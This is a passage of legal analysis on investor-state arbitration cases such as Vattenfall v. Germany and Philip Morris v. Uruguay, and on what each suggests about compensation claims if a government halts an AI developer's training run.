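After Germany settled with Vattenfall, which considered the station's environmental conditions too strict, the European Commission challenged the original approval as too lax. In March 2015 taz, a Berlin newspaper, reported that the Commission was taking Germany to the EU Court of Justice to protect fish in the Elbe. The court ruled against Germany in 2017 because Hamburg had approved the station without properly assessing the harm to fish in protected areas upstream.

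A halted AI developer might prefer a concession of this kind to money, because it could resume training before its rivals got too far ahead. A tribunal would be unlikely to order one, but a government may offer one to avoid the risk of a large award. If the government had halted the run because the model might cause a catastrophe, looser conditions could harm the public far more than paying compensation would have.

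### Nine years of argument over the nuclear closures

Vattenfall filed its second claim in May 2012, over its shares in the Krümmel, Brunsbüttel and Brokdorf reactors. It accused Germany of expropriating its investments, treating them unfairly, failing to protect them, breaking commitments, and acting in an unreasonable and discriminatory way. It demanded €4.7 billion, according to *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, a case record kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

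The tribunal heard the case in Washington in October 2016. The Constitutional Court gave its main judgment about six weeks later, and the arbitrators asked both sides whether it affected the arbitration. The judgment did not bind them, and the treaty covers indirect expropriation, which the court's narrower definition of expropriation leaves out.

In March 2018 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Achmea* against an arbitration clause in a treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia, because arbitrators could decide questions of EU law outside the EU's court system. Germany then asked the Vattenfall tribunal to dismiss the case, arguing that EU law also barred a Swedish company from bringing a claim against it.

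The arbitrators refused that August, in ICSID's *Decision on the Achmea Issue* (2018). They found that the Energy Charter Treaty offers arbitration to investors from every member state and makes no exception for claims within the EU. The EU had put such exceptions, called disconnection clauses, into other treaties since 1988, and had proposed one for the Energy Charter Treaty, but the negotiators dropped it. Article 16 also prevents states from using another agreement to take away an investor's more favourable rights. The arbitrators added that *Achmea* concerned a treaty between two countries, whereas the EU itself had joined the Energy Charter Treaty and accepted arbitration under it. They concluded that if EU governments saw a conflict with EU law, those governments would have to change the treaty.

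A tribunal could apply this reasoning to a future AI treaty. Suppose a government halts a training run because the AI treaty requires it to, and the developer sues under an older investment treaty. If the investment treaty contains a clause like Article 16, the tribunal may hold that the AI treaty does not reduce the developer's rights. Governments negotiating an AI treaty could reduce this risk by stating expressly that it prevails over their investment treaties with each other, but this would not change the rights of investors from countries that did not join.

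In November 2020 the Vattenfall tribunal held a week-long hearing by video on damages, although it had not yet found Germany liable. It was considering liability and damages together because neither side had asked it to decide liability first, as it had offered to do in 2014. Vattenfall was reducing its claim as the Krümmel company sold unused electricity allowances to other reactors and as money came in from salvaged parts. An AI developer that sold its chips after a halt could expect to deduct the proceeds from its claim in the same way.

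The two sides settled and suspended the case in March 2021, and the tribunal closed it on November 9. In ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021), the arbitrators described the case as a dispute over whether the owners should receive compensation when a democratic decision closes their plants "prior to the end of their economic life", but they did not answer that question. They wrote that the case had never been about "whether Germany should or should not have nuclear power plants".

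### The settlement in figures

Germany agreed to pay four companies a total of €2.428 billion, according to the Bundesumweltministerium's summary of the negotiations, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. Some reports misprint the total as €2.8 billion. Most of the money was for electricity that Vattenfall and RWE could no longer generate under their 2002 allowances, and the rest was for frustrated investments.

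| Company | Lost output (€ million) | Frustrated investments (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 |
| RWE | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285 | 142.5 | 2,427.5 |

Germany paid Vattenfall €33.22 per megawatt-hour for 35.3 TWh of allowances that nobody would use, or about €1.173 billion. E.ON bought another 13 TWh from Vattenfall at €13.92 per megawatt-hour, and Germany paid the €19.30 difference between that price and €33.22, or about €251 million. Germany's two payments add up to €1.424 billion. The ministry's figure is slightly higher because the contract uses more exact quantities, including 35.356 TWh of unused allowances. With the €181 million from E.ON, Vattenfall received about €1.606 billion in all.

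About 94 percent of the public money therefore went to companies for allowances they held by law but could not use. Germany paid nothing for the electricity that the cancelled extension would have allowed, and only a small amount for the investments it had encouraged. Most AI developers have no comparable promise that they may do a certain amount of training. A developer that relied only on a favourable new law would be closer to EnBW, which received €80 million, than to Vattenfall.

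### Whether the arbitration raised the price

Vattenfall was the only one of the four companies with a treaty claim, and it received 59 percent of the money. The arbitration may have raised the price, and the timing supports this. Germany reached the deal about four months after the damages hearing, and the contract obliged Vattenfall to drop the case. When parliament passed its first compensation law in 2018, the government expected to pay no more than about €1 billion.

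RWE's payment is the best evidence against this view. As a German company, RWE could not bring a treaty claim, but it received the same €33.22 per megawatt-hour as Vattenfall. Vattenfall received more in total because it had more electricity it could not generate. E.ON owned half of Krümmel but received nothing for lost output, because it could use its share of the allowances in its other reactors. The payments for lost output went to the two companies that the Constitutional Court had said were entitled to a remedy. The contract the government sent to parliament, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), also describes the payments as carrying out the court's rulings.

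The equal rate does not completely rule out that the arbitration had an effect. The court had allowed compensation below full value, so the government could have pressed for a lower rate. If it offered Vattenfall a higher rate to end the arbitration, it could hardly have given RWE less, because the court had objected to unequal treatment. In that case, RWE may have benefited from a treaty claim that it could not have brought on its own.

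The rate was also more than twice what E.ON was willing to pay for the allowances, but E.ON's offer was a poor guide to their value because, as the court had already recognised, the few possible buyers could dictate the price. The court's 2020 order also rejected the 2018 compensation scheme, which alone could explain much of the increase over the government's earlier estimate. The constitutional rulings therefore explain why Germany had to pay and which companies it had to pay for lost output. The arbitration may have increased the amount, but there is no good evidence of how much.

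A developer's lawyers will probably still cite the €1.425 billion as the price of stopping a dangerous technology. UNCTAD's record helps them because it lists the amount beside the €4.7 billion claim, although it also shows that the case ended before any decision on liability. A government can reply that Germany would have owed RWE, and probably Vattenfall, much of this money even without an investment treaty.

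### Claims within the EU since the settlement

Vattenfall would find it much harder to bring the same claim today. In September 2021, two months before the nuclear case formally ended, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Moldova v. Komstroy* that investors from one EU country cannot use the Energy Charter Treaty to bring arbitration against another. Many tribunals still hear such claims, because they consider themselves bound by the treaty and not by the EU's court. But courts in EU countries must follow *Komstroy*, so an investor that wins will usually have to look for the losing state's assets outside the EU. In 2023, for example, the High Court of Australia allowed investors to have an award against Spain recognised there.

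The dispute over the Dutch coal ban shows how EU governments can use this rule. In 2019 the Netherlands passed a law that ends coal-fired electricity by 2030. Two German companies, RWE and Uniper, had opened coal-fired stations there only a few years earlier, and both brought Energy Charter Treaty claims in 2021. RWE asked for about €1.4 billion. The Netherlands asked German courts to declare the arbitrations inadmissible, and the Federal Court of Justice did so in July 2023. Uniper had already given up its claim as a condition of its rescue by the German government during the energy crisis, and RWE withdrew its claim later in 2023.

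The companies had also sued in the Dutch courts, and a district court in The Hague rejected their claims in November 2022. The court accepted that the ban interfered with their property, but considered the burden fair because they could have foreseen limits on coal and had about ten years to adapt. An AI developer ordered to stop immediately would have a better argument about the time to adapt. Even if a much shorter transition period would be fair for AI, the government would still have to explain why it had offered none.

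Many states have also left the Energy Charter Treaty. Germany, France and Poland left in December 2023, and the United Kingdom and the EU left in 2025. For 20 years after a state leaves, the treaty continues to protect investments made before it left. Investors from outside the EU can use this rule against Germany. In 2023 the Swiss utility Azienda Elettrica Ticinese, which owns part of a German coal-fired power station, brought a claim over Germany's plan to phase out coal.

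For AI companies, the right to arbitrate now depends heavily on where the owner is based. A French developer with a data centre in Germany would have to rely on the courts. An American developer would probably be in the same position, because the United States has no treaty with Germany that lets investors sue directly, and owning the data centre through an Irish subsidiary would not help. Investors from some other countries can also use a bilateral investment treaty. Germany had more than 130 of these in 2009, according to Bernasconi, although the older ones did not give investors a right to sue. A Gulf state's investment fund might be able to take Germany to arbitration over a halt to training even if the Constitutional Court refused to hear its complaint.

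## Philip Morris v. Uruguay

Unlike Germany, which settled, Uruguay got a ruling on whether it had broken its investment treaty. In July 2016 a three-member tribunal dismissed every claim that Philip Morris had brought over two cigarette packaging rules, which Uruguay had adopted to carry out the World Health Organization's tobacco convention. The tribunal used the convention mainly as evidence that the rules were reasonable. A government that halted AI training after an international finding would probably ask a tribunal to use the finding the same way.

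### Two packaging rules and a $22 million claim

Uruguay banned words such as "light" and "mild" from cigarette packets in 2005. Manufacturers dropped the words but kept selling each brand in several colours, and health officials believed that smokers still thought some versions were safer. In August 2008 the health ministry limited each brand to a single presentation. Abal Hermanos, Philip Morris's Uruguayan subsidiary, chose to keep Marlboro Red and withdrew Marlboro Gold, Blue and Fresh Mint. In all, it withdrew seven of its thirteen variants, and those seven had provided about 20 percent of its sales in the country.

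In June 2009 a presidential decree enlarged the health warnings from 50 to 80 percent of the front and back of every packet, leaving 20 percent for brand names and logos.

Philip Morris International is an American company, but it owned Abal through a Swiss subsidiary, so it could use a 1988 treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. Abal and two Swiss subsidiaries filed the claim in February 2010. They wanted Uruguay to withdraw the rules and pay for losses up to the withdrawal, or else to pay at least $22.267 million plus interest, down from the $25.743 million they first requested. Philip Morris also sued Australia over plain packaging, but the claim failed on jurisdiction in 2015.

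By the time ICSID issued the award, the two sides had spent about $27 million on the case, more than the companies were claiming. Uruguay won on every claim, and the tribunal ordered the companies to pay $7 million of its $10.3 million in costs, as well as about $1.5 million in fees for the arbitrators and ICSID. Uruguay had to cover the remaining $3.3 million itself.

### Trademarks, variants and profits

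The companies still owned their trademarks, so they claimed indirect expropriation. Uruguay replied that they had lost nothing they owned, because registering a trademark does not give the owner a right to use it. The tribunal partly agreed, holding that an owner can stop others from using the mark but cannot insist on using it when the state regulates the product. If researchers discover that a food additive causes cancer, for example, the government must be able to ban it even though the manufacturer has registered the additive's name.

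A government could make a similar argument about an AI developer's trade secrets, because a halt would not disclose them. The argument would depend on local law, since the tribunal based its conclusion on Uruguay's trademark law and the international agreements behind it.

The tribunal accepted that trademarks are property and that a state can expropriate them, so it had to consider how much the companies had lost. It quickly rejected the claim over the larger warnings because packets still carried the Marlboro name and other recognisable elements, and the smaller space for them could not have had a substantial effect on the business.

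The claim about the single presentation rule was harder to decide. Philip Morris argued that each variant was a separate investment and that Uruguay had destroyed seven of them. Uruguay compared the company to the owner of thirteen buildings. It argued that seizing one building would expropriate that building, but that if the state banned the use of seven because they contained asbestos, a tribunal would have to consider the effect on the owner's investment as a whole. The arbitrators thought that the right approach depends on the facts. They looked at Abal's whole business because the rule had affected all of it and Abal had responded by changing prices across its range.

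Abal's gross profit was higher in every year from 2009 to 2013 than it had been before the rules, except in 2010, when Abal sold cigarettes below cost for a time. The companies' own accounting experts said that Abal was profitable and would have been more profitable without the rules. The tribunal held that a state has not indirectly expropriated an investment that keeps sufficient value, even if the investor earns less than it otherwise would have.

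The same reasoning would apply to a developer that could still sell its existing models. But the tribunal compared the loss with Abal's business in Uruguay, not Philip Morris's worldwide sales. A foreign developer whose only investment in a country is a data centre built for training could therefore show a proportionally larger loss than one with thousands of subscribers there.

### An exception that the treaty does not mention

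The tribunal could have ended its analysis of expropriation there. But the parties had argued at length about Uruguay's police powers, so it gave as a second reason that the rules were a valid use of those powers.

Philip Morris had a good textual argument against this. The treaty allows expropriation only if the state acts for a public purpose and pays compensation, and it has no exception for health measures. The company argued that a public purpose, as one of the conditions for a lawful expropriation, could not also release the state from paying.

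The tribunal interpreted the investment treaty using Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires interpreters to take account of other rules of international law that apply between the parties. Those include customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. The tribunal found that under customary law a state does not expropriate when it regulates in good faith and without discrimination to protect public health. On this reading, Uruguay did not need an exception to the duty to pay compensation, because a valid health measure does not count as expropriation under the treaty.

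As evidence of the customary rule, the tribunal cited a 1961 draft convention by Harvard scholars, a 1987 restatement of American foreign relations law, a 2004 OECD paper and a series of arbitral awards, most of them made since 2000. The oldest decision it cited dated from 1903, when a claims commission held that a state was not liable for reasonable measures during an epidemic. Scholars and arbitrators produced most of this material, whereas custom is supposed to come from what states do.

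Newer treaties are the best evidence of states' own views. Under the 2004 US and Canadian model treaties, non-discriminatory health and safety rules are not indirect expropriation, except in rare circumstances. The EU's trade agreement with Canada has a similar clause. The tribunal thought that these clauses only confirmed existing law, though an investor could argue that states would not have added them if the older treaties already contained the rule.

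The tribunal also required a measure to be proportionate. The EU–Canada agreement describes its rare exception similarly, as a measure so severe in light of its purpose that it appears "manifestly excessive". A developer would rely on the proportionality requirement if a government halted all training indefinitely because of a risk that closer supervision might have controlled.

### The tobacco convention as evidence

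The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control dates from 2003 and had 180 parties when the tribunal decided the case. Uruguay ratified it in 2004, while Switzerland signed but never ratified it.

The convention requires its parties to prevent packaging that creates a false impression that one tobacco product is less harmful than another. It also requires health warnings, which must cover at least 30 percent of the main surfaces of the packet and should cover at least 50 percent. Guidelines that the parties adopted in November 2008 recommend making the warnings as large as possible. The guidelines therefore encouraged Uruguay's 80 percent rule, but the convention did not require it. Neither document mentions limiting each brand to a single presentation, which was Uruguay's own way of meeting the duty to prevent misleading packaging.

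Philip Morris complained that Uruguay had adopted both rules without researching whether they would work. The tribunal held that Uruguay did not need to do its own studies, because the convention and its guidelines already drew on a large body of research, and a country with limited technical and economic resources could rely on that research. The tribunal also cited a 2006 American case in which the judge used tobacco companies' internal documents and found that the companies, including Philip Morris, had misled smokers about "light" cigarettes.

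Most governments could make the same argument about AI, because few have the staff or computing capacity to test the most advanced models themselves. It would be harder for the United States and the United Kingdom, which have their own testing institutes. If an institute had tested the developer's models, a tribunal would probably ask what it had found, particularly if its results differed from the international finding.

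The convention also helped Uruguay on legitimate expectations. Philip Morris said that the government had encouraged it to invest, and the president did grant Abal tax breaks in 2002 to expand its production. But the tribunal found no specific commitment about future tobacco rules. It said that, given the widespread international concern about smoking, a cigarette company could only have expected regulation to become stricter. The tribunal did not explain how this applied to an investor that had bought Abal in 1979, more than two decades before the convention. An AI developer could argue that only the international warnings that existed when it invested should count against it.

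The arbitrators said that Uruguay might not be able to invoke the convention to excuse a breach of the investment treaty, because Switzerland was not a party to the convention. They did not have to decide this, since they found no breach. Instead, they used the convention as a "point of reference" for judging whether the rules were reasonable, and Philip Morris's lawyers did not object.

The difference matters for an AI treaty because some developers' home states will probably not join it. Even if the treaty cannot override those developers' rights, a state that halts training can use a finding made under it as evidence against any investor, because a model's danger does not depend on which states have ratified the treaty. Whether the finding is binding also matters little for this purpose, as Uruguay benefited from guidelines that only made recommendations.

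### Submissions from the health organisations

In January 2015, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the convention's secretariat asked to submit a brief, and the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) asked to submit its own in March. The tribunal admitted both briefs because of the organisations' expertise. The WHO brief concluded that substantial evidence supported large graphic warnings and a ban on brand variants. It acknowledged that Uruguay was the only party to the convention that had banned variants for being misleading. PAHO called Uruguay's measures reasonable and said they had reduced smoking.

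The tribunal relied on both briefs when it found that the rules were connected to their purpose, although neither came from a neutral expert. PAHO's brief openly supported Uruguay's defence and described the country as a role model for the world. The tribunal refused a brief from an intellectual property association, partly because some of Philip Morris's lawyers held positions there. It also rejected the campaign group Avaaz, which had applied late and had not shown any special knowledge.

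An international AI body could expect to be heard on the same basis, but its independence might be harder to establish. Many of the experts on advanced models work for the companies that build them. If a rival's employees had helped to write the body's finding, the halted developer would ask the tribunal to give it less weight. If the body had publicly campaigned for the halt, the developer would argue that the Philip Morris tribunal had accepted PAHO's submission too readily.

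### How much the tribunal left to Uruguay

Philip Morris also claimed that the rules were arbitrary and so breached the duty of fair and equitable treatment. It argued that the margin of appreciation belongs to European human-rights law and does not apply in investment cases. The tribunal disagreed, at least for matters such as public health, and said that governments deserve "great deference" on what their countries need. It quoted an earlier award in which the only test was whether there was "a manifest lack of reasons for the legislation".

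The tribunal accepted that the 80 percent figure for the size of the warnings was arbitrary in one sense, since Uruguay could equally have chosen 75 or 85. But somebody had to set a figure, and nothing in the treaty made 80 percent unfair if 50 percent was fair. A government that set a computation threshold for halting training runs could make the same argument, because any threshold will look arbitrary beside one slightly higher or lower.

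The tribunal also considered it unnecessary to decide whether the single presentation rule had worked, because the rule only had to be reasonable when Uruguay adopted it. The evidence on its effects was mixed. In surveys cited in the award, the share of smokers who wrongly believed that light cigarettes were less harmful fell from 29 to 15 percent after the rule. But in 2012, 29 percent still described their own brand as light, mild or low in tar, and 91 percent believed that companies were selling the same cigarettes under different names. Smoking also declined in this period, but Uruguay had raised taxes and banned smoking in enclosed public places too, so nobody could isolate the effect of the packaging rules.

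This approach would help a government that halted training to prevent a catastrophe, because the government could never prove that the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. The developer would have to show that the government had no reasonable basis when it ordered the halt.

### Born's dissent

All three arbitrators accepted the 80 percent rule but split two to one on the single presentation rule. Gary Born, whom Philip Morris had appointed, thought this second rule was arbitrary and disproportionate. He stressed in his *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion* (2016) that the convention neither required nor mentioned such a rule and that no other country had adopted one. Uruguay suggested that other states, including Ecuador, had considered adopting one but held back because of the arbitration. Born found no independent evidence of this.

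Born also examined how Uruguay had made the rule. It first appeared in a draft on July 28, 2008, which was on its way to the minister four days later. Philip Morris had asked for every document showing that officials had discussed the rule. Uruguay produced six, mostly announcements of committee meetings, and none mentioned it. Officials testified that discussions had taken place, but Born did not believe a ministry could have considered the matter seriously without leaving a written record.

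Born also thought the rule fitted its purpose badly. Uruguayan law already prohibited misleading packaging. The new rule added a ban on harmless variations, such as seasonal designs or packets in another language, but allowed Abal's main competitor, a Uruguayan company, to sell its old colour variants under new brand names. Born would have upheld a narrower ban on different colours, even though he found the evidence for it unimpressive.

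He accepted that tribunals owe governments substantial deference, but rejected borrowing the European court's margin of appreciation. He wanted tribunals to check that a measure has at least a minimal rational connection to its aim and is not disproportionate to it. He thought a government has a weaker claim to deference for its expertise when there is no evidence that it used that expertise.

The majority admitted that the written record was thin and called the rule a "bright idea". But they accepted Uruguay's explanation that smokers compare the versions of a brand and assume that one must be safer, so the rule was meant to remove the comparison. They expected a new kind of rule to cover some harmless packaging and miss some misleading packaging. They also noted that the treaty does not stop a state from being the first to try something.

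The majority's explanation answers Born's point about harmless variations better than his point about the competitor's new brands, which gave smokers much the same comparison. Born has the stronger argument on the lack of written records, and the majority could dismiss it only because the convention had already supplied the research. A government that ordered an AI halt within days would be in a similar position to Uruguay's. It could explain why it had not commissioned studies first if it could cite an international finding, but the missing records would be much more damaging if it could not.

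The votes also suggest that a state is safer when it stays close to international recommendations. The guidelines encouraged warnings larger than 50 percent, and no arbitrator objected to Uruguay's rule on warning size. One arbitrator, Born, objected to the rule that Uruguay had devised itself. If an AI body recommended stricter security and a government responded by banning the training run, the developer could use Born's reasoning to argue that the recommendation did not support a ban.

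Born also dissented on one other claim, that Uruguay's courts had denied Abal justice. The Supreme Court had rejected Abal's constitutional challenge because it read the tobacco law as not allowing the ministry to require warnings larger than 50 percent. The country's highest administrative court then read the same law as allowing 80 percent and rejected Abal's other challenge. Born would have upheld the claim because Abal had lost twice on contradictory grounds and had no further court to appeal to. The majority found the result surprising but not serious enough to breach the treaty.

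### A disputed danger and a complete halt

Philip Morris did not dispute that smoking causes fatal diseases. More than 5,000 Uruguayans were dying each year from diseases linked to tobacco, and the tribunal emphasised the "strong scientific consensus" about the effects of smoking. It deferred to Uruguay on how to deal with this acknowledged danger. It did not have to decide what a government may do when experts disagree about whether a danger exists, as they do about catastrophic risks from AI training.

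How much an international finding would help the government defend the halt would depend on its contents. A finding that a particular model had helped testers design a dangerous pathogen would establish a concrete danger. A finding that experts were divided on whether future models might escape human control would establish that the concern was serious, but the developer could quote the same document to show that the danger was unproven. The government could probably still show that it had some reason for the halt, since that test does not require a consensus, but it would find it harder to show that stopping the run was proportionate.

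The developer's own records may provide evidence that the finding lacks. Philip Morris's internal documents helped show that the company knew how smokers understood its "light" brands. AI companies publish reports on their models' dangerous capabilities, and a tribunal could treat these as admissions that the danger is real, even if the developer argues its safeguards are sufficient.

A halt would also do far more damage than a packaging rule. When the tribunal found both rules fair, it noted that their impact on Abal had been relatively minor and that Uruguay had only limited the use of trademarks, not banned cigarettes. If a halt destroyed most of a developer's local business, the state could no longer argue that the investment had kept its value. It would have to rely on its police powers, which were only an additional reason in the Uruguayan case. Other tribunals do not have to follow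 the award, and one reluctant to leave a ruined investor without payment could treat the police-powers reasoning as unnecessary to the result.

However, the police powers defence has succeeded for complete bans. The tribunal cited *Chemtura v. Canada*, in which the tribunal upheld Canada's ban on the pesticide lindane, and *Methanex v. United States*, in which a methanol producer challenged California's ban on a petrol additive made with methanol. The United States won in 2005 because the ban was non-discriminatory, served a public purpose and followed due process. But Methanex could still sell its methanol for other uses. A ban on all large training runs would leave a developer with fewer alternatives if its local business consisted of training.

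Both Uruguayan rules applied to every cigarette company, domestic or foreign. A government that halted one foreign developer while local companies kept training similar models would not have that advantage. It would need evidence that the halted model was more dangerous than the others, and an international finding about AI in general would not be such evidence.

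## Four disputes in which a state invoked an international agreement

Uruguay used the WHO tobacco convention as evidence and paid no compensation. Other states that relied on an international agreement have had mixed results. Canada defeated a claim over a pesticide but lost one over toxic waste, and Egypt and Costa Rica both had to pay after stopping planned tourist resorts to protect the land.

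### The Canadian review of lindane

Lindane is an insecticide that Canadian farmers used to protect canola seed. In February 2002 Canada's Pest Management Regulatory Agency cancelled the registrations that allowed Chemtura, an American company, to sell lindane there. The agency had found too small a safety margin for workers who treated and handled the seed. Chemtura sued under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which let investors from the United States, Canada and Mexico bring claims against each other's governments. It asked for US$83.1 million and later reduced its claim to $78.6 million, according to the foreign ministry's case summary, Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*.

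In August 2010, the NAFTA tribunal in *Chemtura Corporation v. Government of Canada* rejected all of the company's claims. The award traces the dispute to a trade problem. In January 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that importing canola seed treated with the pesticide lindane was illegal. Canadian growers feared for their exports and asked manufacturers to stop selling lindane for canola. Canada and the United States recorded this plan in a farm trade understanding in December 1998, and Canada's pesticide regulator announced its review of lindane in March 1999. Chemtura argued that officials had started the review to settle the trade problem and had intended to ban lindane all along.

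Canada relied partly on the Aarhus Protocol, a 1998 agreement on long-lasting pollutants that some 30 countries adopted. The protocol limited lindane to six uses and required a reassessment of those uses within two years of its entry into force, but it did not require a ban. Claire Franklin, who ran the agency at the time, testified that countries with their own bans had pressed Canada to adopt one, and that Canada had refused to agree until its scientists had done a review. The tribunal accepted her testimony and found that the agency had acted within its mandate and because of Canada's international obligations. It also found that Chemtura had not met the demanding standard of proof for bad faith. Canada's refusal to promise a ban helped its case because it suggested that Canada had not made the decision in advance.

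The agency finished the review ten months late. A Board of Review, which Canada set up afterwards, thought the agency had not justified one of its safety factors, and the board's findings gave some support to Chemtura's complaint that it had too little opportunity to comment. The tribunal still found no breach, because it considered the process as a whole. The board had given Chemtura another chance to make its case, and the agency had then re-evaluated lindane and reached the same conclusion.

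Chemtura's own records also weakened its argument that it had not realised how much the review would depend on the risk to workers. Officials had raised health risks at a meeting in May 1999 and workers' exposure at another in October 2000, and a senior executive had listed worker exposure among the agency's concerns in his notes of the second meeting. A developer that had discussed a model's dangers with a regulator for months would have similar trouble claiming that a halt on those grounds surprised it.

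Both sides agreed that the arbitrators should not decide whether lindane was dangerous. The tribunal still cited other countries' regulation and international agreements as evidence that the concern was real. It listed more than 20 restrictions and reviews, starting with a Hungarian restriction in 1968. Unlike the Philip Morris tribunal, it declined to apply a general margin of appreciation. It treated the agency's expertise as one of the facts to weigh, although this made little difference to the result.

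The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim first because lindane had provided only about a tenth of the Canadian subsidiary's sales, and the subsidiary's total sales later recovered to their earlier level. The state's police powers were a secondary reason, as in the Uruguayan case. The tribunal ordered Chemtura to pay the US$688,219 cost of the arbitration and C$2.9 million of Canada's legal costs.

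An AI treaty could follow the Aarhus model by requiring states to review large training runs without deciding the result for them. A government that then halted a run could cite the treaty as its reason for the review and give its own reasons for the halt. Timing would be a problem, however. The lindane review took more than two and a half years, and Chemtura could keep selling the product for other crops while it went on. A government that feared a catastrophe would probably halt the run before reviewing it, and would then have to defend the first months of the halt without a finished review.

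### The ban on exporting PCB waste

S.D. Myers, an Ohio company, destroyed waste containing PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. It wanted to import Canadian waste, most of which was in Ontario and Quebec. That was much closer to Ohio than to its main competitor's plant in Alberta, which gave S.D. Myers an advantage. The United States had long banned such imports, but in October 1995 the EPA gave S.D. Myers permission to start the following month. On November 20, Canada's environment minister banned the exports. Canada lifted the ban in February 1997, but an American court stopped the imports that July.

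Canada defended its ban by citing the Basel Convention, a 1989 agreement on the movement of hazardous waste between countries. The convention encourages countries to dispose of their own waste and generally prohibits trade in it with countries that have not joined, such as the United States. However, it allows members to make separate agreements with non-members, and Canada had had one with the United States since 1986. In *S.D. Myers, Inc. v. Government of Canada* (2000), the NAFTA tribunal therefore rejected the argument that the convention required Canada to close the border.

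NAFTA's rule for such conflicts gave the Basel Convention priority once all three NAFTA countries had joined the convention, but a state that could meet its Basel obligations in several equally effective ways had to choose the one that least conflicted with NAFTA. The United States had not joined, so the rule did not apply. The tribunal thought Canada would probably not have satisfied it anyway, because other options were available. A future AI treaty could contain a similar rule, which would make a halt hard to defend if a milder measure would have worked equally well.

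The evidence of Canada's motives hurt its case even more. Canadian waste companies had lobbied the minister to keep the border closed, and she had said publicly that Canadians should dispose of the waste in Canada. The tribunal concluded from the government's documents and statements that the ban was mainly meant to protect those companies from American competition, and found no legitimate environmental reason for it. It accepted that Canada had a legitimate interest in keeping its disposal industry alive, and that this was consistent with the convention. But Canada could instead have subsidised the industry or sent it the government's own waste.

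The tribunal found that Canada had breached its duty to treat American investors no worse than Canadian ones in similar circumstances. By a majority, it also found a breach of fair and equitable treatment, mostly because of the same discrimination. The second finding is now a weak precedent because the three NAFTA governments issued a binding interpretation in July 2001 that a breach of another NAFTA provision does not by itself establish unfair treatment.

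S.D. Myers lost its expropriation claim. The ban had delayed its entry into the Canadian market by about 18 months, and the tribunal did not consider a delay a taking. The company said it had lost its lead over competitors because of the delay, and the tribunal thought this might be relevant to damages for the other breaches. An AI developer that lost its lead during a temporary halt might therefore fail to prove expropriation but still recover some of its losses if it could prove discrimination.

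S.D. Myers had claimed US$53 million. It received C$6.9 million in damages and costs, according to Global Affairs Canada. The NAFTA tribunal awarded no punitive damages and, according to its 2002 decision on the amount, compensated only losses that the ban had directly caused.

The ruling on liability outraged environmentalists. A statement published by IATP (2000), an American trade-policy institute, called it the first known case of a trade treaty openly undermining an environmental agreement. This overstates the decision, since the tribunal found that the Basel Convention had not required the ban. But the criticism has some force. Canada's policy of disposing of its own waste matched one of the convention's aims, and Canada still had to pay because of how it pursued that policy.

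An American AI developer could not bring either of these claims against Canada today, because the agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 does not let American investors take Canada to arbitration. Tribunals under other treaties may still follow the reasoning in both awards.

### Land for a Costa Rican national park

Santa Elena was a property in north-western Costa Rica with more than 30 kilometres of Pacific coast. A company owned mostly by Americans bought it in 1970 for about US$395,000 and planned to build a resort and homes there. On May 5, 1978, the government expropriated it to enlarge a national park that was too small to support stable populations of pumas and jaguars. The government offered about $1.9 million. The company accepted the expropriation but wanted $6.4 million.

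The two sides argued over the price for two decades, much of that time in the Costa Rican courts. Costa Rica agreed to arbitration in 1995, after the United States delayed a $175 million development loan under a law against unpaid expropriations. According to *The Santa Elena Case*, a comment in a Columbia University arbitration journal, Costa Rica still had not paid for the land or received title to it when the tribunal gave its award, almost 22 years after the decree.

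In the ICSID case *Compañía del Desarrollo de Santa Elena, S.A. v. Republic of Costa Rica* (2000), Costa Rica submitted detailed evidence that international law obliged it to preserve the site it had expropriated. The tribunal declined to examine this evidence because it could not affect the compensation owed, writing that the international source of the duty to protect the environment "makes no difference". It accepted that conservation was a legitimate public purpose, but held that a state that expropriates land for a public purpose must still pay for it.

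Investors can quote that sentence against almost any state that invokes an international agreement, but it applies to fewer cases than its wording suggests. Costa Rica admitted that it had expropriated the land, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether an environmental rule that only restricts an owner is an expropriation. The Chemtura tribunal did consider that question, and the state's purpose mattered to its answer. A government that halted AI training would argue that it had not expropriated anything, and *Santa Elena* would become relevant only if the government lost that argument.

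The tribunal's finding on when the taking occurred may be more useful to a developer. The company still possessed the land, but the tribunal held that the taking had occurred on the day of the decree, because from then on the company could neither develop the property nor sell it for a significant price. It added that a decree freezing the use of property while officials decide what to do can itself be a taking if they take longer than is reasonable. A developer could compare this to a halt that leaves it with a half-trained model and no date for a decision. The government would reply that the Costa Rican decree announced an expropriation from the start, whereas a halt might end with permission to continue.

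The tribunal valued the land at $4.15 million as of 1978, halfway between the two sides' estimates from that year. The company had asked for more than $40 million, based on what the land was worth in the late 1990s. Interest increased the award against Costa Rica to $16 million. The tribunal allowed some compound interest because the company had waited so long for compensation, but not the full amount, because the company could still make limited use of the property.

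### The resort near the pyramids

In September 1974 Egypt's tourism minister signed an agreement with Southern Pacific Properties (SPP), a resort developer based in Hong Kong. SPP and a state-owned tourism company would build resorts near the pyramids at Giza and on the Mediterranean coast. SPP would own 60 percent of the joint venture at Giza, and the state company would contribute the right to use the land. The president approved the use of the land by decree in 1975, and construction at Giza began in July 1977. By May 1978 the joint venture had sold 386 building plots for $10.2 million and had started on roads, artificial lakes and a golf course.

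The project had become controversial by then because opponents feared it would damage undiscovered antiquities. On May 27, 1978, after the national antiquities authority had confirmed remains in part of the area, a ministry declared the land protected public property. The next day, the investment authority withdrew its approval of the resort. SPP won $12.5 million in a first arbitration, but a French court annulled the award because Egypt had not agreed to that form of arbitration. SPP then took the case to ICSID.

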